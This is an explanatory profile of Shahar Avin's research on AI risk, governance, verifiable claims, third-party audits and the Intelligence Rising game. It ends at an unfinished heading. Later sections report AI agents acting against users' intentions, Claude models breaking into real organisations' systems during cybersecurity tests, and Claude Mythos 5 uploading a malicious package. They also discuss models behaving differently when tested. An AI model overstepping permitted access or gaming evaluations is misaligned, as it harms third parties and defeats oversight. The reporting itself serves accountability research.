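# Shahar Avin on verifiable claims, AI governance and the Intelligence Rising game

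## Avin's career and his research on how AI could cause catastrophe

Shahar Avin studies practical ways to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The University of Cambridge lists him as a senior research associate at its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He has written on the misuse of AI, nuclear weapons, ways for outsiders to check what AI developers claim, and the regulation of powerful systems. He also works on Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the race to advanced AI. Most of his papers have several authors and some have dozens, so a paper's conclusions do not always show what he thinks.

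### Career and the work of CSER

Avin took his first degree in physics and philosophy and has worked as a software engineer at Google, according to Fundación Bankinter's short profile, *Shahar Avin*. His Cambridge doctorate, in the history and philosophy of science, was about how a state should rationally divide its money among scientific research projects. The thesis was titled "Breaking the grant cycle", according to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge. According to the Bankinter profile, his research at CSER is about how to put risk reduction into practice where uncertainty is high and the people involved have conflicting interests. His methods include workshops, agent-based models (computer simulations of many interacting actors) and, according to his Cambridge biography, "frequently asking naive questions".

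The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn started CSER in 2012 (Physics Today, 2026). Its researchers study dangers that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and advanced AI. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a CSER submission to the UK Parliament, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues distinguished global catastrophic risks from existential risks. A global catastrophic risk threatens severe loss across the whole world; some researchers put the threshold at a tenth of the human population, others at ten million deaths. An existential risk threatens extinction, or permanent and drastic damage to what humanity could become. Humanity could recover from a global catastrophe, as Europe did from the Black Death, but not from an existential one. Any response to an existential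 risk therefore has to come beforehand, with no past case to learn from, which helps to explain why so much of Avin's work consists of classifications, scenarios and simulated crises.

Most of his AI research is on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use AI. Much of the debate in that field is about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI systems, and the chips that supply it).

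### From a local failure to a global catastrophe

Before 2018, most research on global catastrophes followed one causal chain at a time, from a particular event to mass death. *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures*, proposed a scheme that would fit any such chain. Avin was the paper's first author, and Wintle and Rees were among his five co-authors.

The scheme breaks a scenario into three components: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and the ways people fail to prevent or contain the damage. The authors define a critical system as any system or process whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Critical systems range from the physical conditions of a habitable planet, through the organs of the human body, to food supply, health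 care and utilities. The scheme includes a spread mechanism because a regional crop failure on its own falls far short of a global catastrophe. In the authors' example of an asteroid strike, humanity lacks the technology to deflect the object, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight ruins the global food system.

Weaponised AI is one of the eight scenarios the authors sort in this way, and their remarks on cyber attacks illustrate it. An attacker might use AI to find flaws in common software and write a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The attack could threaten critical systems such as hospitals, power plants and mines. The failure would spread over digital networks at the speed of digital communication, and it would reach further as the worm copied itself. The authors also look for human failures at several levels. Engineers might misjudge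 the danger, a company might have poor incentives or too few security staff, and governments might neither monitor the threat nor enforce rules across borders.

Breaking scenarios down this way makes it easier to see where one precaution would protect against several hazards. Asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so a way to produce food without it would help in each case. Likewise, digital systems that keep running through errors and attacks would be useful whether or not an attacker used AI. Avin and his co-authors cautioned that a measure that addresses many risks still has to be compared with others on probability, effectiveness and cost. The scheme doesn't provide those numbers. They also counted advanced AI among the "more speculative" dangers, in contrast to nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic.

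The human component is the least developed part of the paper. The authors thought it would divide the scenarios too finely to fit in their table, so they illustrated it with the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also had to promote it. Much of Avin's later work on AI concerns failures of this kind. Beard and Hobson (2024) reprinted the classification in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. They also reprinted a 2020 paper by Avin and 23 co-authors on a "living bibliography" of existential risk, which combines crowdsourcing with machine learning to find relevant new research.

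### Deliberate misuse

The classification leaves open how an attacker would use AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examines that question at length. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors, from universities, think tanks and AI companies, are listed in order of contribution. Avin is second, after Miles Brundage, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Cambridge describes Avin as co-lead author.

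The authors considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. They looked at cases where someone sets out to undermine another party's security. They left out harms that arise without malice, such as mass unemployment or a race in which competing groups cut corners on safety, though they called such threats "real, important, and urgent".

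They expected AI to change the threats in three ways, most directly by making attacks cheaper. A criminal who wants to trick people into giving up their passwords has had to choose between sending everybody the same crude message, which fools few of them, and writing a convincing one for each victim (spear phishing). The tailored messages work better but take hours of skilled labour to research and write. If AI does that work, more people can afford such attacks, make them more often, and aim them at more victims.

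AI could also make new attacks possible. No human team could steer a swarm of thousands of tiny drones, but software might. Relying on AI also exposes defenders, because an attacker can corrupt the data a system learns from or craft inputs that cause it to make mistakes. Finally, the authors expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

The report works through these changes in three domains of security:

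- Digital security: automated hacking, tailored phishing, and synthetic speech that imitates a person the victim trusts.
- Physical security: attacks with drones and autonomous weapons, and interference with machines such as driverless cars.
- Political security: mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. The authors worried most about authoritarian states here, but thought that democracies too could lose the ability to hold truthful public debates.

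Their four main recommendations are broad. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take seriously that others can misuse their work, let this influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harm. The field should borrow good practice from fields with more experience of such problems, especially computer security. A wider range of experts and affected groups should join the discussion. None of these recommendations creates a legal duty or specifies who would enforce one. The more specific ideas appear as topics for further research: hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses, assessing the risks of a paper before publishing it, and monitoring resources that AI depends on, which would include compute. Some of these ideas reappear in the 2020 report on verifiable claims, which Avin also co-led.

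Recent evidence gives some support to the forecast by Brundage and Avin's group that AI would make attacks cheaper. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international assessment of AI risks, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from a tenth of the time in early 2024. It also reports that underground marketplaces now sell pre-packaged tools. The tests don't show how criminals use the models. The marketplaces are better evidence of misuse, because buyers can attempt attacks without the skill to build the tools themselves, which widens the pool of attackers as the group expected. Neither finding measures how much damage has followed.

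The 2018 report's predictions seem to have been early, at least about hacking. Its five-year window closed in February 2023, and a year later models still failed nine in ten of the apprentice-level tasks. Progress since then has been fast. In February 2026, Seger wrote in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* that AI agents were outperforming highly skilled hackers. She also describes a fraud, without dating it, in which faked videos of trusted figures such as the British consumer finance broadcaster Martin Lewis led one person to put £76,000 into a fund that did not exist. The 2018 report had warned of such impersonation. It left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI in the long run, and these examples do not settle the question.

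### Nuclear escalation

A cyber attack is far more dangerous when its target is connected to nuclear weapons. In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, a chapter in a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Avin and Amadae (2019) studied the systems around the weapons: satellites, intelligence gathering, logistics, and the simulators planners use to test strategies. Most writing on AI and nuclear risk has dealt with the possibility that a state might hand launch decisions or missile guidance to a machine. States are more likely to introduce machine learning in the surrounding systems, and they guard those systems less closely. Machine learning makes them harder to protect, because engineers cannot inspect learned behaviour as they can written rules, and an attacker can design inputs that reliably mislead a trained model.

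Avin and Amadae describe how a misunderstanding could lead to war. Many of these systems are "entangled", meaning they serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker could break into one in the belief that it is purely conventional and that the risk of nuclear escalation is low. The state under attack could see an assault on its nuclear forces and respond accordingly. A state that does not know its arsenal has been compromised may also make reckless threats, and one that merely fears its arsenal no longer works may be tempted to strike first. Avin and Amadae concede that it is hard to trace every step from a break-in at the edge of the system to an unauthorised launch, and they could not test their scenarios against classified information. Their case depends on AI making existing kinds of attack cheaper and harder to trace.

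They recommended that nuclear-armed states keep machine learning out of nuclear command, communications and intelligence systems, and treat entangled conventional systems as if they were nuclear. They accepted its use for some defensive monitoring, such as monitoring supply chains. Since no state can stop another from using AI to attack, they also called for an international norm against cyber operations on nuclear systems and personnel. They doubted that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review was wise to hold out nuclear retaliation as a deterrent to cyber attack, because defenders often cannot tell who attacked them and another trigger for a nuclear response could start a war by mistake.

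### Loss of shared knowledge

The nuclear chapter includes a scenario in which one country uses targeted messages and faked videos to weaken another's will to maintain its arsenal. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) examines such manipulation, as well as plain error, across a whole society. Elizabeth Seger led the report and Avin was the second of six authors. It concerns epistemic security, roughly a society's ability to form well-founded beliefs and act on them. The report defines an epistemically secure society as one that reliably averts threats to how it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. With outside participants, the team worked through six imagined crises, including a pandemic, an economic collapse and a state campaign of fake news, and mapped who could interfere with the flow of information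 in each.

The harm is indirect. New technology lets people spread falsehoods easily, and there is so much information that people miss essential messages. Closed groups form online and reject whatever contradicts their beliefs. Recommendation algorithms and software that generates text make it harder to judge a source. As CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* explains, people who disagree about what the crisis is, or whether a proposed response would work, are less likely to act together, so a danger they could have contained does more damage. CSER's example was COVID-19, when false claims about cures and face coverings made a common response harder to organise.

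The remedies include making fabricated information harder to spread, certifying responsible sources, and training specialists whom governments can call on in an emergency. The authors warned against treating the threats as separate problems, since a fix for one can make another worse. Seger has continued this work at the think tank Demos, where 30 experts mapped four new crisis scenarios in September 2025, including a bank run caused partly by deepfakes. She writes that earlier exercises of this type anticipated the communication failures of COVID-19, but she is assessing her own method, and a pandemic was a fairly obvious crisis to imagine. Her example of Metro Bank is more persuasive about how false information can start a bank run. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw their money from the bank although it was solvent, and the rumours were believable because its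 share price had fallen.

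## How outsiders could check what AI developers claim

By 2019, more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, with promises about safety, fairness and privacy. The principles are not binding, and many are so general that it is unclear what a company would have to do differently to follow them. Outsiders usually had only a developer's word that it kept its promises. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed ways for outsiders to check. They pointed to air travel, where passengers rely on a system of technologies, norms, laws and institutions rather than on a manufacturer's publicity about safety.

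The report grew out of a workshop that Avin attended in San Francisco in April 2019. It has 59 authors, and according to a note in the report, those other than the five lead authors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Avin is a lead author, so the report is better evidence of his own views than the long author list would suggest.

### What makes a claim verifiable

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that people can use evidence and argument to judge as more or less likely to be true. A company's promise to follow the data rules it has published qualifies, because an inspector could find a breach. A pledge to "act in society's interests" hardly qualifies, since the company could argue that almost anything it did was consistent with it.

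In computer science, verification often means formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement, given certain assumptions. Avin and his co-authors use the word more loosely. They expected that most important claims about AI would never be certain, but thought developers could offer far more evidence for them than they were giving. In 2020, formal methods for machine learning were at an early stage. They could not handle models as large as those in real use, and many of the properties people care about are hard to state mathematically.

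For broad claims, Avin and his co-authors borrowed a method from the nuclear and aviation industries called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. A developer who wants to show that a system is safe splits that claim into narrower ones, attaches evidence such as test results or design records to each, and explains the argument connecting the evidence to the claims, so that critics can challenge a specific part of the case.

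Verifiable claims might also reduce the pressure on developers to race. A company that cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners has a reason to do the same, much as states that cannot inspect each other's arsenals have a reason to break arms treaties.

### The ten mechanisms

The authors define a mechanism as any process, system or approach that produces evidence about a developer's behaviour. They chose ten, partly because they had expertise in them, and expected others to be identified.

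| Group | Mechanism | Gap it fills |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party audits: an outside body inspects restricted information and reports whether claims hold | Developers have good reasons for some secrecy, but secrecy also lets them avoid scrutiny |
| Institutions | Red teaming: people attack a system as an adversary would | Developers often fail to foresee how their own systems could fail or help criminals |
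| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties: payments to outsiders who report flaws | Outsiders have little incentive to look for flaws and no formal way to report them |
| Institutions | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers rarely publish their failures, so others do not know which risks to ask about |
| Software | Audit trails: logs of how people designed, tested and ran a system | Without records, nobody can trace the cause of an accident |
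| Software | Interpretability: research into how models produce their outputs | It is hard to check claims about a system whose inner workings nobody understands |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Useful techniques exist, but most developers lack the skills to apply them and there are no common standards |
| Hardware | Secure hardware for machine learning | Strong protections exist on ordinary processors but not on specialised AI chips |
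| Hardware | Precise measurement of compute | Developers have no standard way to report the computing power they use |
| Hardware | Compute for academic researchers | Universities cannot afford to test or reproduce the largest systems |

Several of these measures depend on one another. An auditor needs an audit trail to inspect. Compute records would also help, because if a company has much more computing power than it reported using on the audited project, the auditor can ask what the rest was used for. The paper also notes that chips are easier to count and track than data or code, which makes compute a possible target for regulation.

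Their recommendations were modest. They wanted pilot schemes for bounties, a detailed account of the compute used in a single project, and a task force to study how audits could work and who would pay for them. They did not call for mandatory comprehensive compute reports because they were unsure a common standard was feasible.

### A worked example: translating a confidential document

One of the report's opening questions is whether a user can verify the privacy claims of a machine translation system before giving it sensitive documents. The report does not work through this example, but its descriptions of the mechanisms mostly answer the question. Suppose a lawyer wants to translate a contract, and the provider promises that its staff will not read the text and that other customers will never see any of it.

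An auditor could examine the provider's access logs, retention rules and training data, and report whether the company had kept its promise. An audit can cover the whole organisation, including what employees do with documents after the translation. But the lawyer would have to trust the auditor, and the finding would apply only to the period it covered.

Secure hardware gives evidence about the machine at the moment of use. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects its contents even if an attacker controls the rest. The hardware can use a secret key to sign a measurement of the software it is running, a procedure called remote attestation. The lawyer's computer can compare this measurement with that of a version independent experts have examined, and send the contract only if they match. Attestation establishes which program will handle the text, but somebody still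 has to read the code to check that it is harmless. Researchers have also found ways around the protections of some enclaves. Using an enclave can also reduce performance. In one experiment the authors cite, training an image-recognition model in an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and its accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%.

Encrypted computation and differential privacy are two techniques for privacy-preserving machine learning. With encrypted computation, a model processes a customer's contract without decrypting it, so the provider never sees the text, but the computation takes longer. Differential privacy matters if the provider later trains a model on its customers' documents, because the model can memorise passages that another user might then extract. It limits this risk by adding a controlled amount of random noise during training.

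*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* describes differential privacy in words. The standard definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε limits how far one person's data can shift the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor is e^0.1, or about 1.105, so the lawyer's documents can raise the probability of any output by at most about 10.5%. This increase is relative, so a 1% chance that the model produces a certain sentence could become 1.105%.

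The paper illustrates the role of noise with a survey. Each respondent flips a coin and answers honestly if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and the second flip determines their answer. People whose true answer is yes will then say yes three-quarters of the time, and those whose true answer is no will say yes a quarter of the time. Any individual can plausibly deny their answer, but the noise largely cancels out in a big sample: if 40% of respondents say yes, the true share is about 30%. The three-to-one ratio corresponds to an ε of about 1.1, so ε = 0.1 is a much stricter guarantee.

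Even the strict version may protect less than the lawyer expects, because it covers only one person's data. If ten customers upload documents containing the same trade secret, together they can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^1, or about 2.7. The paper also warns that non-experts may have a different idea of privacy in mind. Differential privacy makes it hard to tell whether someone's record was in the data, but people can still infer things about that person from general patterns. It also doesn't stop the provider's staff from reading the contract when it arrives, so the enclave, encryption or an audit would have to help with that.

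### The 2021 paper and the problem of cooperation

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) is a shorter, updated version published in *Science*, with Avin as the first of 12 authors. It leaves out the three hardware mechanisms and sorts the other seven by whose behaviour each would change. Red teaming, audit trails, interpretability and privacy-preserving machine learning improve the developer's own practice. Audits, bounties and incident sharing give outsiders reasons to examine developers and pass on what they find.

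The 2021 arrangement treats red teaming as part of a developer's internal work, whereas the 2020 one grouped it with audits as an institutional mechanism. The change fits the practice of the time, when most AI red teams worked inside large company and government labs. Customers gain little assurance from a red team that shares its findings only with its employer.

Incident sharing is a collective action problem. A developer that publishes an account of its own failure harms its reputation, while its competitors learn from the mistake without harming theirs. If they keep quiet about similar failures, the honest company also looks like the most dangerous one. Each developer therefore has a reason to stay silent, even if they would all benefit from everyone sharing. Avin and his co-authors suggested that regulators could make reporting compulsory. Until then, developers could report anonymously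 to a trusted third party, which would remove identifying details before publishing. Anonymity reduces the harm to a developer's reputation, but it also prevents customers from knowing which company to avoid.

Competing companies that cooperate on safety also risk breaking antitrust law. In the United States, courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, such as price fixing, and judge others by their overall effect on competition. A safety motive is not a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that price competition between them endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. American authorities accept that joint work can benefit consumers, for instance by spreading know-how, but they weigh this against harms that include slower progress. Sharing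 lessons from accidents is therefore easier to defend than agreeing to delay new products.

Avin and colleagues thought independent third parties could remove much of the difficulty. An outside red team or auditor can work with several companies without the companies exchanging secrets. Common standards are safer if governments impose them, if companies develop them openly and adopt them voluntarily, or if everyone can use them on fair terms.

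### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Brundage later left his policy job at OpenAI and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of the leading AI companies (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). In the same month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed outside assessment in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and concluded that rigorous auditing of frontier developers, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist. Avin was not among the 48 authors. They found that most evaluators had the same access to a model as any customer, tested it once although companies keep changing their systems, and worked under confidential contracts. Few examined how a company makes decisions about safety.

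The paper proposes four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second, for the companies closest to the state of the art, would give auditors more internal information, so they would have to take less on trust. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. These levels are considerably more specific than the 2020 proposal for a task force.

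A few reviews already reach the first level, in the authors' view, including a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's later reviews suggest that such work can produce real criticism. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), which saw non-public material, found in its original review that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. In a separate review of the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but called several of the supporting claims weak. METR was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and would have been less persuaded by the company's written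 case alone.

Twitter ran an early trial of bounties in July 2021, paying researchers to find biases in its image-cropping algorithm. The legal position of outside testers was still unsettled in 2026, so Brundage and colleagues asked for "safe harbors", rules that would protect people who test AI systems in good faith.

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to public authorities. Beyond incident reporting, the rules differ in which risks they cover. According to Brundage's group, the EU's code of practice fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover only information security and leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

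Most of what outsiders know about incidents inside AI companies still depends on what the companies choose to tell them. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 cases in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied internal models and non-public information for it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of voluntary disclosure. Published on 30 July, it reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and it urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own nine days earlier. The timing fits the idea that companies find it easier to disclose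 incidents after a rival has done so, but Anthropic also had to notify the victims, which would have made it hard to stay silent.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected the first. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff had found some that the original search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had attributed the break-ins mainly to operational failures, since the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It released the transcript of the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a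 public software repository and 15 systems installed it.

The correction supports the 2020 report's case for third-party checks, because preparing for an outside investigation exposed a gap in the internal one. But outsiders could not have told from the July disclosure that it was incomplete. Anthropic and METR have agreed terms for an investigation of at least eight weeks, and Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff.

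### Objections and the authors' replies

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report, acknowledges that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, which are usually of more interest to society. A company can show that a model scores well on a particular safety test much more easily than it can show that the model is safe. Splitting the broad claim into smaller ones helps, but somebody still has to judge whether the smaller claims together support the broad one. In its sabotage review, for example, METR accepted the overall conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak.

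Passing a test may also show little about how a system behaves outside it. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose engines ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test. Interpretability research might help by showing what happens inside a model, but Avin and his co-authors warned in 2020 that developers could also use it to give clear but misleading explanations.

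Keeping auditors independent is a harder problem for the proposal. The 2020 paper left open whether developers, the wider industry or taxpayers should pay them. The 2021 paper added that audits can build trust only if people trust the auditors and if failing an audit has consequences. Brundage's 2026 group found that evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The group cited Enron and Wirecard as warnings against auditors earning most of their income from a few large clients. Its remedies include new ways of paying auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that can discipline auditors.

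Until such rules exist, the company under investigation sets the terms. When METR looked into OpenAI's July 2026 incident, it could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. But OpenAI twice invited the investigators back when the data they had received was inadequate. METR could publish useful findings, but it had no right to the missing evidence.

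A company can use red teaming for show by announcing that experts attacked its model without revealing how long they had, what they could see or what they found. Avin and his co-authors acknowledged in 2020 that having a red team is evidence of safety only to the extent that its methods work and the company can demonstrate that it uses them. They favoured a professional community that would share methods across companies, but feared that testers who all used the same approach would miss the same flaws. Sincere testing can also fail. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how recklessly Claude Mythos 5 could behave, because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

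*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* does not present its mechanisms as sufficient. People may not check a claim even when they can, and the paper considers it wrong to leave the burden to consumers, who often put convenience ahead of their stated concerns about privacy. Exposing a false claim may also change nothing, since the people harmed may lack the power to make a company act. The paper therefore argues that regulation is needed both to compel developers to provide evidence for important claims and to limit uses of AI where society cannot yet ensure responsible development.

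## How the Intelligence Rising game works and what 43 games showed

In *Exploring artificial intelligence futures* (2019), which he wrote alone, Avin compared tools for thinking about the future of AI. He concluded that none could predict it reliably, and asked what else each was good for. Novelists and filmmakers can explore freely, but they have to entertain, which favours extremes. Specialists offer detailed arguments from their own fields, but their predictions tend to be inaccurate. Surveys record what experts believe but not why. Past trends are easier to agree on, but a technology can suddenly depart from them.

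Avin thought role-play deserved more attention because it could draw on the other tools. Experts and non-experts could start from a scenario grounded in data and research, then explore it together. He also noted that gaps in the players' knowledge can derail a session, and that much depends on the participants' expertise and the facilitator's skill.

Avin had been working on games about AI since 2017, so he was not a neutral judge. His reprinted survey, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), cites one he made with S. Shapira, a modification of the computer game *Civilization V*. The player can win by building a superintelligence, but an unsafe one could cause an existential catastrophe.

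### From a three-person exercise to a structured game

According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, Avin conceived the game after joining a three-person role-play about AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, "which did not end well". The other two players were Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who worked at the institute. Over the next two years Avin developed a free-form version with James Fox, an Oxford computer scientist, and Ross Gruetzemacher, who teaches business analytics at Wichita State University. In 2019 a larger group turned it into a structured tabletop game, and during the pandemic the team moved it online.

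Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, explained why they thought the method suited the subject. From earlier writers on games and forecasting they took five conditions:

- The outcome depends on how several actors' decisions interact.
- Nobody knows the full range of options.
- Many complex organisations may have to work together.
- Large changes are likely.
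- The decision-makers are in conflict.

A race to advanced AI plausibly meets all five. That makes role-play a reasonable choice, but it doesn't make the results accurate.

Experiments give some support to role-playing as a way to forecast conflicts. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, reported that role-players predicted decisions in five actual situations correctly in 56% of 143 predictions. Experts using their own judgement were right in 16% of 172 predictions. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, compared methods on eight conflicts. Role-players who interacted with each other were right 62% of the time, compared with 31% for game theorists (specialists in the mathematics of strategic choice) and 32% for students using only their own judgement.

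Interaction between players seems to matter more than the change of viewpoint. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked people, including 27 naval postgraduate students they counted as experts, to predict decisions in nine conflicts by imagining themselves in each party's position. This did not make the forecasts more accurate. When groups of novices played the parties and dealt with one another, they predicted 60% of the decisions. A group can play out how each side responds to the other's last move, which is hard for one person to work out alone.

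These studies are not fully independent, since Green reused five conflicts from earlier research. They also tested single decisions in conflicts whose outcomes the researchers knew. Intelligence Rising involves many decisions over a decade or more, about technology that does not yet exist. Even if players had an independent 60% chance of getting each decision right, they would get five in a row right only about 8% of the time. The experiments support using interacting players rather than lone experts, but they give little reason to treat the story of any one game as a forecast.

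In the free-form games, Avin and colleagues suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had a 10% chance of happening, so that groups would explore surprising events as well as likely ones.

### One turn, step by step

Four teams play the structured game, two as governments and two as technology companies. In the 2020 version these were the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent, and two players in each team took named roles such as president or head of the AI laboratory. Each turn covers two years, and a session of about four hours often covers ten to fourteen years.

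Each team has a budget and three kinds of power. Soft power is influence over others, hard power is military strength, and cyber power is the ability to break into computer systems and defend one's own. Teams also have a limited capacity for AI research, which includes researchers, data and compute.

A technology tree shows how AI advances depend on one another. The online version has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. Research unlocks further research, along with products and capabilities such as the automatic discovery of software flaws. Many products create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce.

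The fourth and last level is radically transformative AI (RTAI), which changes society as deeply as farming or the industrial revolution did. It can be a single system that pursues its own goals or a large collection of specialised AI services.

Each turn starts with negotiation. Each team then chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything its players can think of, and divides its research capacity among projects. The limit of two forces teams to prioritise, so a government that uses both actions on winning an election has none left for AI that turn. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and may keep their actions or research secret. The facilitator, who runs the game, then decides what happens, sometimes using dice.

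The following invented turn combines moves described in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025). The American government persuades Alphabet to announce a joint safety research programme. Alphabet does so but secretly assigns most of its researchers to building more capable systems. China uses one action to expand its chip factories and the other to copy Alphabet's work through a secret cyber operation. The American government, impatient with Alphabet, also tries to nationalise it.

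The facilitator resolves the cyber operation using the teams' cyber power and a dice roll, and privately tells China's players the result. Nationalisation in the United States needs extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. The facilitator then describes the new state of the world and the next negotiation begins, though Alphabet may not know that its secret project has been discovered.

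### Why several winners can be worse than one

Reaching RTAI does not guarantee a team a win, because its system may be unsafe. The facilitator judges how safe the system is likely to be, and a dice roll then determines whether it is safe. Often more than one team reaches RTAI on the final turn. Each team then rolls separately, and a single unsafe system gives the game a bad ending.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each system has an 80% chance of being safe. If three teams deploy, the chance that all three systems are safe is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The chance of a bad ending rises from 20% with one team to 49% with three, although no team has become more careless. To bring that risk back to 20%, each system would need about a 93% chance of being safe. If racing also led the teams to cut safety work, lowering each system's chance to 70%, all three would be safe only about 34%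 of the time.

The separate rolls assume that the systems fail independently. Real developers use similar methods, so their systems might well be safe or unsafe together. In the extreme case where all three always succeed or fail together, the probability stays at 0.8. Sharing effective safety research would also improve every team's odds, but a rival can use the same help to deploy.

### What the facilitators saw

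Gruetzemacher, Avin and Fox ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling nearly 200 hours of play. Avin ran 20 of them, some with a colleague. A study of the games appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Futures* in 2025. Avin was the second of its four authors.

Alexander Saeri, the one author who had not run games, led the three facilitators through a structured elicitation, a planned procedure for drawing out what they had learned. He first gave each facilitator the notes they had made after their own games, though such notes existed for only 17 of the 43 games. They agreed on three questions, wrote their answers separately, and then grouped the answers together. Much of the study is therefore informed recollection. It mostly describes frequency in words such as "often" and "quite a few", so readers cannot calculate rates from it.

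Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events. Governments, and sometimes companies, broke into rivals' systems to take research or model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a trained model. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI and the other in hacking, so the second could suddenly close the gap by stealing the leader's work. Teams that had spent hours building a lead found they had neglected to protect it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought a build-up of cyber power could be more destabilising than a military one, perhaps because teams can hide it.

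Companies spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. As RTAI came within reach, they put most of their resources into capability, then hurried to fill the gaps in their safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it. Governments usually reacted late, and some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies pursued large-scale automation of jobs or RTAI itself.

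China usually allied with its company, and the United States with one of its own. In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The attacks were mostly cyber operations or conventional force, but a few games included nuclear weapons. A state that expects its rival's AI to end its independence has little to lose by attacking. The facilitators therefore came to think that a treaty guaranteeing every state's autonomy after RTAI was often necessary for a good ending. They also became more willing to accept China winning the race, if such a treaty protected Western states.

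Treaties to slow RTAI development or pursue it jointly were rare, and they often failed. When teams signed one, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply. The more effort the teams had put into verification, the harder it was to cheat. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected anyway. Players seldom prioritized third-party audits of the kind Avin had proposed in 2020.

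Restrictions on chips did not reliably stop the race either. In about a third of the more recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly because of compute, including by seizing its chip factories. This set American companies back considerably, but progress continued and mistrust grew.

### Nobody delayed at the end

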